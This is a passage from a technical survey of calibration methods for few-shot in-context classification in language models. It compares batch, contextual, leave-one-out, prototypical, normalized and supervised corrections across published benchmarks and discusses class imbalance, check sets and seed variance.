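The same arithmetic produces errors when the classes are uneven. If all four reviews were positive, the uncorrected predictions would all be right and the correction would make two of them wrong. With two labels, batch calibration always assigns each label to at least one input, unless the model scores all inputs alike. Very confident predictions can also distort a small batch. If the first review had a probability of 0.999, the threshold would rise to 0.91 and the second review's label would change to Negative.

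Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks, most of which involve two or more texts. They used one demonstration per class and five sets of demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations for QNLI.

| Method | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.2 ± 1.9 | 66.2 | 64.7 ± 3.5 | 75.2 |
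| Contextual | 56.9 ± 3.3 | 62.4 | 69.7 ± 4.9 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.6 ± 3.5 | 65.0 | 69.0 ± 3.3 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical | 69.8 ± 17.7 | 67.7 | 61.0 ± 15.3 | 76.1 |
| Batch | 82.5 ± 1.8 | 74.4 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models, but it lowered accuracy on some datasets. PaLM 2-L lost about three points on each of two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. Without demonstrations, the accuracy of PaLM 2-S on CB fell from 85.7% to 67.9%. CB's uneven classes may be the reason, but its test set has only 56 items, so the drop is a difference of ten answers.

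About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong results. If inputs arrive gradually, the evaluator can update the average after each small batch. Early predictions then use a rougher estimate than later ones, so in an evaluation it is better to compute the average once, at the end. Either way, the predicted label for one input depends on which other inputs are in the test.

An evaluator with labelled data can adjust the strength of the correction by subtracting γ × b(y), choosing the γ that gives the best score on that data. With 128 labelled examples per class, this raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. MRPC gained 5.7 points and CB gained 8.9, while four other tasks lost between one and two points each.

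### The demonstrations

A few-shot prompt already contains realistic inputs, the demonstrations, but it also contains their labels, which the model could copy. Reif and Schwartz avoid this with *leave-one-out calibration*. They remove one demonstration from the prompt, put its text where the test input would go, and record the label probabilities. They do this for each of the k demonstrations, keeping the others in their original order.

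As in BiasScore, the estimate averages within each class first, and then across the n classes:

p̂(y) = (1/n) × Σ over classes ℓ [ average of P(y | xᵢ, C without i) over the demonstrations i of class ℓ ]

The correction then divides by p̂, as in contextual calibration. Suppose a prompt has three positive demonstrations and one negative. When each is left out in turn, the model gives Positive a probability of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 on the positive demonstrations and 0.60 on the negative one. The plain average is 0.75. The class averages are 0.80 and 0.60, so p̂(Positive) is their mean, 0.70. Averaging by class keeps the extra positive demonstrations from being counted as bias.

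The method adds k model runs per prompt and needs no data beyond the demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz developed it with instruction-tuned models in mind. These models are trained on well-formed requests, so their responses to "N/A" or random words may be weak evidence of how they treat real inputs.

Each run measures the bias of a prompt that differs slightly from the test prompt. Removing the last demonstration, for instance, can change which label comes last. The mismatch is worst when a class has only one demonstration, because removing it leaves the class out of the prompt. An eight-shot prompt for the six classes of TREC has four such classes. Reif and Schwartz say that k has to be large enough for the method to work, but for tasks with many classes the number of demonstrations per class is probably a better guide than k.

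### Clusters of outputs

*Prototypical calibration*, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate a prior. It treats the label scores of each unlabelled input as a point in space and looks for one cluster of points per class. Zhou and colleagues give the model of the clusters as

P(p) = Σ αⱼ × G(p; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here p is the list of label scores for one input, and G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each cluster has its own centre μⱼ, spread Σⱼ and share αⱼ of the inputs. Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing them until the result settles. The evaluator then matches clusters to labels and gives each test input the label of the cluster that fits it best.

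Clustering can produce a curved boundary between the labels, which shifting a threshold cannot. It adds no model runs if the evaluator clusters the test inputs. But Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy stabilised only with more than 500 unlabelled inputs. Their results also varied widely, even though they ran the procedure from 100 random starting points. On BoolQ, PaLM 2-L scored 90.0% without correction and 64.4 ± 22.4% with it.

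Matching the wrong cluster to a label in a two-class task swaps every answer, which could explain such large swings. More classes also make the fit harder, since fitting the cluster model means estimating 11 numbers with two labels and 1,679 with 14. The method did work well in some cases, such as CB, where it raised the accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 45.7% to 81.1%.

### Labels with several tokens

All the corrections so far need one score per label, and the choice of score matters a great deal when labels have several tokens. The probability of a whole label is the product of its token probabilities, which penalises long labels. The usual remedy, as in Brown and colleagues' tests of GPT-3, is to take the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product for a label with n tokens. This mean is also biased, because a token that is easy to predict from the ones before it raises the label's score. For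 example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the mean for "Business & Finance" whatever the text is about.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, combine the geometric mean with contextual calibration. Their *normalized contextual calibration* computes

s(y | x) = P(y | x, C)^(1/n)

score(y) = s(y | x) / s(y | content-free input)

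They average the content-free scores over five placeholders, which are the empty string, a space, "N/A", "MASK" in brackets and "Lorem ipsum".

Dividing the plain products instead can give badly wrong results. In an invented example, one label has one token and another has four. With a placeholder input, every token has a probability of 0.1. With a real input, the probability of the short label's token rises to 0.8, while that of each of the long label's tokens rises only to 0.2.

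| | Ratio of products | Ratio of geometric means |
|---|---|---|
| One-token label | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 8 |
| Four-token label | 0.2⁴ / 0.1⁴ = 16 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 |

The input favours the short label much more strongly, but the ratio of products picks the long one.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show the effect with an irrelevant label. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentiment task with the usual five labels, from "very positive" to "very negative", and added the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth. The input was an enthusiastic product review, and the right answer was "very positive". The plain product of token probabilities chose "positive". The geometric mean chose the Dickens passage, with a score of 0.41, because each next word of a famous passage is easy to predict. Contextual calibration with products also chose the passage, with 0.99. The normalized version chose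 "very positive", with 0.81.

Their main experiments cover eight datasets with 4 to 150 classes. They used five demonstrations, balanced as far as possible, and repeated each test with five seeds. These are the mean macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset (classes) | Product, uncorrected | Geometric mean, uncorrected | Contextual calibration, product | Normalized contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
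| AG News (4) | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 (5) | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| Yahoo (10) | 61.3 | 60.6 | 8.1 | 65.1 |
| DBPedia (14) | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |
| TREC-50 (50) | 28.2 | 29.3 | 0.2 | 33.8 |
| Banking77 (77) | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 55.9 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 73.1 |
| Average | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

A model that gave every input the same label would score a macro-F1 of 1.0 out of 100 on DBPedia. The original version of contextual calibration would not collapse this way, because Zhao and colleagues scored labels by a single token. But that version can't tell "very positive" from "very negative", because both start with "very". On five models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the normalized method beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points on average.

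The gains are largest where the prompt shows few of the classes. Five demonstrations cover at most 5 of the 150 classes in CLINC150, and the prompts had no instruction listing the classes. Listing them would give the uncorrected model more information and might reduce the gains.

On AG News and SST-5, where five demonstrations cover every class, the normalized method scored below the better of the two uncorrected scores for all five models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that such prompts already define the labels well enough and that the correction only does harm. However, results in their appendix suggest that the placeholders are the problem. When they combined the geometric mean with batch calibration on Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the uncorrected product on AG News, at 83.8, and beat it by 7.2 points on SST-5, at 49.5.

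Across all eight datasets, the batch version averaged 65.9, a version with random words from the task averaged 65.6, and the placeholder version averaged 63.5. Without the geometric mean, batch calibration averaged 22.2 and domain-context calibration averaged 17.7. So for long labels, the scoring rule mattered far more than the choice of inputs for estimating the bias.

### Prompts that change with each query

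Similarity search gives each test input its own prompt and its own bias, so calibrating with placeholders or random words requires extra model runs for every input. Batch calibration still adds little computation, but it averages over many different prompts, so it can remove only the bias they share.

Tan and colleagues get a signal about each prompt from the same run that produces the prediction. As a model reads a prompt, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position, including the positions just before the demonstrations' labels. A demonstration's *surprise* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave its true label. If the true label is "Positive" and its probability was 0.9, the surprise is 0.11. If the probability was 0.2, the surprise is 1.61.

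Tan and colleagues added one more demonstration to a fixed prompt on four two-class datasets and measured how the model's overall preference changed. The more surprising a positive example was, the further it shifted the preference towards Positive, and the same held for negative examples and Negative. With few demonstrations, they also saw an offset away from the label the model had just read, which is the opposite of recency bias and fits the brake heads that Gao and Gao describe.

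*Surprise calibration* turns this into a correction in three steps:

1. For each demonstration, record a number for every class c, which is −log P(c) if c is the true label and +log P(c) if it isn't. A positive example with P(Positive) = 0.2 gives +1.61 for Positive and −0.22 for Negative.
2. Feed these numbers, in the order of the demonstrations, to a small neural network called a GRU, which reads a sequence step by step. It returns an adjustment a(c) for each class.
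3. Add the adjustment to the log-probability of each label for the test input: score(c) = log P(c | x, C) + a(c).

The evaluator has to train the GRU on labelled queries from the same task. Each training query takes one model run, and the test inputs then need no extra runs. The method requires probabilities inside the prompt as well as for the answer, so it suits models that the evaluator runs directly.

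Tan and colleagues tested surprise calibration on eight datasets with three demonstrations per query, chosen by word overlap. Average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration reached 76.5% and 78.8% without any labelled data. The fairest comparison is with linear probe calibration, a simpler correction that also learns from labelled examples. It reached 76.8% and 79.6%, one to two points below surprise calibration. With 10 demonstrations on four harder datasets, surprise calibration and a version of batch calibration that estimates the bias separately for each query both reached 72.1%, though the batch version needs many more model runs.

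The paper states that the method never did worse than the uncorrected model in its main experiment. This is true of the three-shot results, but with fewer demonstrations the method sometimes did worse. On SST-2, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 78.5% to 76.6% with one demonstration and from 83.5% to 81.2% with two. Prompts this short give the GRU only one or two surprise values to work with.

### Learning the correction from the prompt

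Corrections that only subtract a bias can't help a model that ranks the inputs backwards. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, address this with *supervised calibration*, which learns a slope as well as a shift for each class. They pick one class as the reference and compute, for every other class c,

L(c) = w(c) × log( P(c | x, C) / P(reference | x, C) ) + b(c)

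These values determine the corrected probabilities. With w = 1 and b = 0, the model's predictions are unchanged. With w = 1 and any b, the formula covers contextual, domain-context and batch calibration. A negative w reverses the model's preference between the class and the reference.

Fitting w and b requires labelled examples, which Gundem and colleagues make from the demonstrations. They build shorter prompts from some of the demonstrations and score the rest as test inputs. With four demonstrations, there are 12 ordered prompts of two, each leaving two demonstrations to score, which gives up to 24 training rows. These rows come from only four labelled texts, so they contain much less information than 24 separate examples would.

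Two constraints reduce the risk of overfitting. One penalises corrections that give the same text different probabilities under different short prompts. The other keeps the learned w and b close to the direction of the uncorrected model. For each test input, the method then averages the corrected predictions over several short prompts.

Gundem and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on nine datasets, using 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and five seeds. Their method raised average macro-F1 by 11.1 points over no correction and by 7.1 points over batch calibration, the strongest competing method. Its scores also varied more than those of the other methods. A version with the slope w fixed at 1 still beat the other methods, so only part of the gain comes from the slope. The rest comes from estimating the shift with labelled examples and averaging over prompts.

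The most striking result is on SST-5, where the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct with eight demonstrations rose from 24% to 44%, while the other corrections reached 25%. For "negative" against the reference "very negative", the average learned slope was −0.19 and the average shift −1.29. A slope so close to zero mostly discards the model's original judgement, though Gundem and colleagues interpret the minus sign as reversing it. With these averages, "negative" beats "very negative" only when the model originally rated "very negative" about 900 times as probable. The correction has in effect learned to avoid "negative", which can raise accuracy without making the model any better at telling the two labels apart.

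Supervised calibration's extra accuracy takes more computing time. For 256 test inputs and four demonstrations, it took 23 seconds with one short prompt per context size and 135 seconds with six, while the simpler corrections took about 10.5 seconds. With eight demonstrations, it took 43 to 260 seconds, compared with 11 for the simpler corrections. The number of values to learn also grows with the number of classes, reaching 298 for CLINC150, and a class without a demonstration has no examples of its own to learn from. The nine datasets had at most six classes, so the results don't show how well the method works with many classes.

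### Data, cost and weak points

The table assumes that one prompt serves the whole test.

| Method | Data needed beyond the prompt | Extra model runs | Suitable tasks | Known weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | None | 3 per prompt | Single texts with short labels | Placeholders can look like a matching pair, and they miss domain-label bias |
| Domain-context | About 50 unlabelled texts | 20 per prompt | Single texts whose vocabulary favours one label | Sentence pairs |
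| Batch | About 10 or more unlabelled test inputs | None | Single texts and sentence pairs with roughly even classes | Treats a real difference in class sizes as bias |
| Leave-one-out | None | k per prompt | Prompts with several demonstrations per class | Classes with only one demonstration |
| Prototypical | More than 500 unlabelled inputs | None if the test inputs supply the data | Large test sets with few classes | Unstable clusters, and clusters matched to the wrong label |
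| Normalized contextual | None | 5 placeholders per prompt, scored for every label | Many classes with long labels | Can lower scores when the prompt already shows every class |
| Surprise | Labelled queries from the same task | 1 per training query | Prompts that change with each input | Needs training for each task, and can lower scores with one or two demonstrations |
| Supervised | None | Several per test input | Few classes, where the model ranks inputs badly | Long running time and more variable scores |

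## Testing whether a correction helps on a given task

The researchers who proposed each correction reported most of the gains described so far. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) lists studies in which calibration helped in-context learning, but also one in which the improvement was negligible. Results are more informative when one group runs several corrections on the same models and test items.

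### Several corrections under one protocol

Cho and Inoue averaged accuracy over ten datasets of single texts, using the same default prompts for every correction. The table shows the uncorrected accuracy in percent and how many points each correction added or removed.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.14) | 40.2 | −0.5 | +5.7 | +3.2 |
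| GPT-2 (1.6) | 50.3 | −8.0 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| OPT (2.7) | 51.5 | −8.1 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama2 (6.7) | 57.3 | −5.3 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2 (7.6) | 61.2 | −2.0 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned (7.6) | 66.9 | −2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| Llama3 (8.0) | 64.4 | −9.0 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama2 (13) | 63.5 | −6.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama2 (34) | 66.8 | −4.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned (72) | 72.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

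Contextual calibration lowered accuracy on all ten models, by 4.7 points on average. Batch calibration raised it on eight, and its average gain was 1.9 points. Domain-context calibration raised accuracy on four models and lowered it on six.

Choosing demonstrations similar to each test input helped more than any of these corrections. It raised accuracy on nine of the ten models, and by 7.4 points on average across all ten. Hidden calibration, which classifies inputs by the model's internal activations instead of its label probabilities, gained 8.8 points. Both methods need a pool of labelled examples. Cho helped develop hidden calibration, so that result would benefit from outside confirmation.

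Reif and Schwartz compared three corrections on their 279 tasks, using prompts that included a task instruction. Contextual calibration gave little or no gain in macro-F1 and sometimes lowered it. In instruction-tuned models, it made label bias clearly worse, as measured by both BiasScore and the spread of class accuracies. Domain-context calibration helped most when prompts had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly did not help instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

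Leave-one-out calibration, the paper's own method, did best by a wide margin with 8 and 16 demonstrations. It came close to the macro-F1 of the model fine-tuned on 16 labelled examples, with far less computation. Accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

Guo and Yuan tested whether a correction can rebalance a collapsed prompt. Of the 86 combinations of model and label words they examined with eight demonstrations, 45 had collapsed. They counted a prompt as rebalanced if, after the correction, the model gave each label to between 20% and 80% of the queries.

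| Correction | Collapsed prompts back in balance, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Dividing by the zero-shot probability for the same query | 4 |
| Contextual | 16 |
| Domain-context | 16 |
| Batch | 45 |

Contextual calibration also broke 2 of the 41 prompts that had worked before. Batch calibration's perfect count is weak evidence that it helps, because centring the scores almost forces the model to use both labels. Accuracy is a better test. It recovered on 36 of the 45 prompts, reaching at least 89% on 25 of them. On the other nine, the centred scores carried no information about the query, so the model's answers were balanced but no more accurate than guessing.

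The same happened more often with three label pairs that Guo and Yuan added later, where batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions but accuracy reached 70% in only 207. In their test with four news topics, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions and contextual calibration repaired 49.

*RBCorr* (2026), which introduces a correction of the same name, reports a similar ranking for Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. Batch calibration and RBCorr generally improved accuracy more than contextual calibration did. RBCorr did best on tasks with two or three options, and batch calibration did best on tasks with four.

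### Why the 2021 gains did not carry over

Contextual calibration usually raised GPT-3's accuracy in the 2021 experiments, so its later results are surprising. The comparisons above differ from those experiments in many ways at once, and researchers have tested only some of the possible reasons for the change in results.

Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but they can't explain all of it. GPT-2 XL, the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, gained from contextual calibration in most of Zhao and colleagues' few-shot comparisons but lost 8 points in Cho and Inoue's. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much calibration helped across the models Cho and Inoue tested.

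Reif and Schwartz ran each model with and without instruction tuning and saw more harm with it, so instruction tuning does have an effect. But the method must also have another problem, because the eight models without instruction tuning in Cho and Inoue's table lost 5.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the two instruction-tuned models.

The type of input used to estimate the bias is a better-supported explanation. Leave-one-out calibration differs from contextual calibration mainly in its inputs, and it did much better in Reif and Schwartz's tests. Guo and Yuan found that replacing "N/A" with random words from the task, or with a prompt without content, repaired no more prompts than "N/A" did, and that only averaging over real queries did much better.

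Cho and Inoue's bias measurements fit this pattern. Across models, the bias they measured with an empty query had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.07), while the bias they measured on real test inputs, against the true class frequencies, had a correlation of −0.63. Larger models tended to have less bias on real inputs, so part of that correlation may reflect model size.

One possible reason is that strings like "N/A" are rare in training text, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*. Reif and Schwartz suspect the same of instruction tuning. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

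The effect of a correction also depends on the model's initial bias. Contextual calibration subtracts the separation measured on a placeholder. In a made-up example, if the average separation is 4 on real reviews and 2 on the placeholder, the correction removes half the bias, and the model still labels most reviews Positive.

Guo and Yuan computed this ratio for the 38 most severe collapses. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 prompts with a ratio below 0.55, but four of the five with a ratio of 0.8 or more. It also repaired all seven of the milder collapses. Adding demonstrations could undo a repair. With the labels "positive" and "negative", LLaDA-Base stayed balanced after correction with up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 it again answered "positive" every time.

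Differences between datasets only partly explain when contextual calibration helps. Zhou and colleagues showed that placeholders mislead models on tasks that compare two texts, but Cho and Inoue used only single texts, so this problem does not explain their results. Guo and Yuan's results with four topics suggest that more classes might make the correction harder, but Zhao and colleagues saw their largest gains on DBPedia, which has 14 classes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that contextual calibration was designed mainly for datasets with few, short labels, which may explain its failures on tasks with long labels.

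Prompt format remains untested as an explanation. Cho and Inoue used one simple template per dataset, and Reif and Schwartz used one instruction per task. Neither group ran the 2021 prompts on newer models with everything else unchanged. Differences in the code could also contribute.

### When the test classes are uneven

Corrections that aim for equal label probabilities can do serious damage if the classes are not equally common. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are negative and a correction makes the model answer "Positive" 50 times. At most 10 of those answers can be right, so at least 40 are wrong and accuracy can't exceed 60%. In general,

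maximum accuracy = Σ min(true share, predicted share)

where the sum runs over the classes. Here it gives min(0.9, 0.5) + min(0.1, 0.5) = 0.6. A model that always answered "Negative" would score 90%.

The corrections don't always split predictions evenly between the labels, but they can still make an unbiased model less accurate. Suppose the separation, with Positive as the first label, averages −4 on negative reviews and +4 on positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of zero classifies almost every review correctly. If 90% of the reviews are negative, the average over the whole test is −3.2, and batch calibration sets the threshold there. About 21% of the negative reviews lie above it, so accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 81%.

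There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in practice. Guo and Yuan's two-class queries were balanced, which suits batch calibration. The loss that Zhou and colleagues reported on CB is in the expected direction, but it comes from a very small test.

An evaluator who knows the true class shares can fix this by multiplying the corrected scores by them, as with contextual calibration. This moves the threshold on the separation scale by the logarithm of the ratio between the shares. In the example, log(0.9/0.1) is 2.2, so the threshold moves from −3.2 to −1.0 and accuracy returns to above 99%. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) describes a related method, which adjusts the label-word weights until the average predicted probabilities match the known shares. The method assumes equal shares only if there is no reason to expect otherwise.

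Estimating unknown shares is harder. One standard method, *black box shift estimation*, starts from a small labelled set. Suppose the model answers "Positive" to 8 of 10 positive examples and 4 of 10 negative ones, and to half of the unlabelled test inputs. If π is the share of positive test inputs, then

0.8 × π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.5

and π is 25%. But if the model had answered "Positive" to 3 of the negative examples instead of 4, the estimate would be 40%, and with 5 it would be zero. The closer the model's answer rates for the two classes, the less stable the estimate, so it works worst on the strongly biased prompts that most need correcting.

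Jiang and colleagues tried estimating label shares with black box shift estimation and with expectation-maximisation. The estimates were so unstable that results often fell well below those of the uncorrected model, and datasets with many labels, such as DBPedia, were the hardest. They went back to assuming equal shares, which they name as their main limitation. *OTTER* (2024), which adapts zero-shot classifiers to a given class balance, also uses black box shift estimation and warns that the method's estimates can be heavily biased on real data.

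Switching to macro-F1 can change whether a correction appears to help, even though the predictions stay the same. In the 90-to-10 example, always answering "Negative" gives a macro-F1 of 0.47, while splitting the answers evenly gives at most 0.52. The evaluator therefore has to choose the metric before comparing methods.

### A check on labelled examples

Since published results disagree so much, the safest approach is to test the correction on the task itself. This takes a few labelled examples and almost no extra computation:

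1. Set aside a check set of labelled items that are neither demonstrations nor part of the final test. Draw them at random from the same source as the test, so that the class mix is similar.
2. Build the prompts for several seeds, run each one on the check set and save the raw label probabilities.
3. Apply every candidate correction to the saved probabilities. The uncorrected and corrected scores then come from the same prompts and items.
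4. For each version, compute the chosen metric, the share of answers that went to each label and the accuracy on each class.
5. Pick one version, or no correction, then score the final test. Report the uncorrected score next to the corrected one.

The check set has to be separate from the final test set, because choosing among the corrections on the final test would inflate the score. It should also be big enough to give a useful estimate of accuracy. At around 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 points with 20 items and about 3 points with 200.

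Testing the code first is worthwhile, in case it mistakenly divides log-probabilities instead of probabilities. If the model assigns Positive a probability of 0.618 on a placeholder and 0.70 on a real input, the real input must still be classified as Positive after contextual calibration.

Predicted-label rates and class accuracy are most useful together. This table shows two invented prompts on a check set of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews:

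| | Answers "Positive" | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negative | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, uncorrected | 85% | 98% | 28% | 63% |
| Prompt 1, corrected | 52% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Prompt 2, uncorrected | 85% | 88% | 18% | 53% |
| Prompt 2, corrected | 50% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Both prompts start with the same label bias, and the correction removes it from both. Only the first prompt gains much accuracy, because the model can hardly tell the reviews apart with the second. An evaluator who looked only at the label rates would think the correction had worked on both.

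With two labels, the evaluator can predict from the uncorrected scores whether a correction will help. The *AUROC* is the chance that the model scores a random positive review above a random negative one. Corrections that only move the threshold leave it unchanged. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT2-XL four-shot SST-2 prompts with different mixes and orders of labels. The average AUROC was typically above 0.95 while the average F1 hardly reached 0.8, so a better threshold could have helped a lot. An AUROC near 0.5 would have meant that no threshold could help.

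Class accuracies can also be used to estimate the result on a skewed test set. If 90% of the reviews were negative, prompt 1 would score 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 86, or about 82%, with the correction and 35% without it. If the original bias had instead favored negative reviews, with 98% accuracy on them and 28% on positive ones, the uncorrected prompt would score 91% on the same test set. Correcting it to the same class accuracies as before would then lower the score by about 9 points. A bias towards the common class raises accuracy, so a drop after correction doesn't by itself mean that the correction failed.

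### Using the check as a diagnostic

*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) used the share of positive answers to diagnose models that look for faults in computer logs. Two models, with 14 and 22 billion parameters, classified 150 short log excerpts from each of four systems. Half of the excerpts showed an anomaly. The prompts contained no demonstrations, two fixed demonstrations, or three labelled excerpts similar to the one being classified.

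A configuration counted as degenerate if the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous. Without demonstrations, the larger model, Mistral-Small, flagged 99% or more of the excerpts from one supercomputer and 100% from a cloud system. Its accuracy on these excerpts was about 50%. Its F1 for the anomaly class was between 0.67 and 0.72, close to the 0.67 that a model gets on a balanced test by always answering "anomaly".

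Patel and colleagues then read the label probabilities directly and applied two corrections. The table counts degenerate configurations:

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar demonstrations | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

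Contextual calibration fixed a few prompts but harmed two that had been fine. Using demonstrations similar to the test excerpt removed the problem without any correction. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models needed evidence about the particular excerpt, which a constant shift in the label probabilities can't provide.

Batch calibration's result is odd because the method rebalanced every collapsed two-class prompt in Guo and Yuan's tests. A few extreme scores can leave a lopsided split by pulling the average far from the typical score, but a fault in the scoring code could have the same effect. The table counts only lopsided configurations, so it doesn't show whether the corrections changed accuracy.

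These counts also come from label probabilities, whereas the main benchmark scored answers that the models generated in a structured format. Patel and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Their warning applies to anyone who corrects probabilities for a system that will generate its answers. When Guo and Yuan built the contextual correction into the generation process of three diffusion models, it cleanly repaired only a handful of 96 conditions.

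Counting answers works even when a service returns no probabilities. Patel and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 once on the same logs without demonstrations, and it called 51.8% of all excerpts anomalous, close to the true 50%. But the rate was 92% on one system and 11% on another, so the evaluator should count the answers for each dataset separately.

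## Running several seeds and finding what drives the spread

After balancing the demonstrations and perhaps choosing a correction, an evaluator still needs to know how much the score depends on chance. The standard deviation over several seeds reflects only the factors that varied between runs.

### What can change between runs

Five things can move a few-shot score while the model and the task stay the same.

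| Source of variation | What a new seed usually does |
|---|---|
| Choice of demonstrations | Draws new ones from the pool |
| Order of demonstrations | Reshuffles them |
| Prompt format, including label words | Nothing, unless the evaluator deliberately varies it |
| Test items | Nothing if every run uses the whole test set, but a new draw if each run uses a random subset |
| Randomness in the model's output | Nothing if the evaluator reads label probabilities, but written answers can differ on every run |

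Some studies use seeds for other things. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions when new evidence arrives. Each of its 20 seeds generates new test conversations, so the spread across seeds comes from the items, not the demonstrations. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose demonstrations based on a model's internal features. Its seed determines which labelled examples the method learns from, while the test items stay fixed.

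*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) covers both fine-tuning and in-context learning, but a seed controls different things in each. In fine-tuning, the seed sets the random starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples, so each seed produces a different model. In a few-shot test, the weights stay fixed and each seed produces a different prompt. The typical seed deviation in fine-tuning studies is therefore no guide to the deviation to expect in a few-shot test.

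### How far order, examples and format move the score

Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2 ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of four demonstrations. Order also had a large effect with only two. Accuracy was 88.5% with a negative review of a Disney sequel first and a positive review second, and 51.3% with the two swapped. Adding demonstrations didn't reliably reduce the spread, which was still high with 16.

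Lu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022. According to Pecher and colleagues' summary, changing only the order of the examples could take a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. Lu and colleagues also found that an order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, even within the same family.

A range like 54.3–93.4% is not comparable with a standard deviation, because it gives the worst and best results from many prompts and tends to widen as the evaluator tries more of them. For the same model and dataset, the standard deviation over five random sets of four demonstrations was 10.2 points. Both figures indicate an unstable test, but the 39-point gap between the best and worst prompts is larger than the typical difference between two runs.

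Format can matter as much. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested 21 models on four datasets. They combined different ways of introducing the input ("text:", "sentence:") and the label with different separators, which gave 216 formats for SST-2 and 168 for each of the other datasets. For every model they drew three sets of demonstrations and ran each with ten random formats. The table shows accuracy on DBPedia with four demonstrations, in percent, with standard deviations over the 30 runs.

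| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 44 ± 23 |
| Falcon 7B | 49 ± 18 |
| Falcon 40B | 54 ± 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51 ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60 ± 5 |

The larger models varied less here, though not in every case, and even the largest had standard deviations of up to 35% of their mean across the four datasets. The 30 runs differ in both demonstrations and format, so these figures combine the two effects.

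Voronov and colleagues found that the best formats for one model did not carry over to others, or even to a different set of demonstrations for the same model, so an evaluator cannot rely on one good format. They also could not identify any label phrase or separator to avoid, because parts that did badly on average sometimes combined into a very good format. Contextual calibration had the highest mean accuracy more often than the other prediction methods they tried, but it was more sensitive to the format than *channel prompting*, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

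Averaging the model's predictions over several formats raised mean accuracy and made the result depend less on which formats the evaluator picked. This score describes how the model performs with a group of prompts rather than with any single prompt.

### Measurements on newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues measured the effects of demonstration order and selection separately for 15 models. They tested several sets of demonstrations, each in several orders. For the order effect, they computed the standard deviation across the orders of each set and averaged it over the sets. For the selection effect, they applied the same permutation to every set, computed the standard deviation across sets and averaged it over the permutations. The table gives some results in percentage points.

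| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all 15 models, order moved accuracy by 2.0 points and selection by 2.3. These effects are much smaller than GPT-3's.

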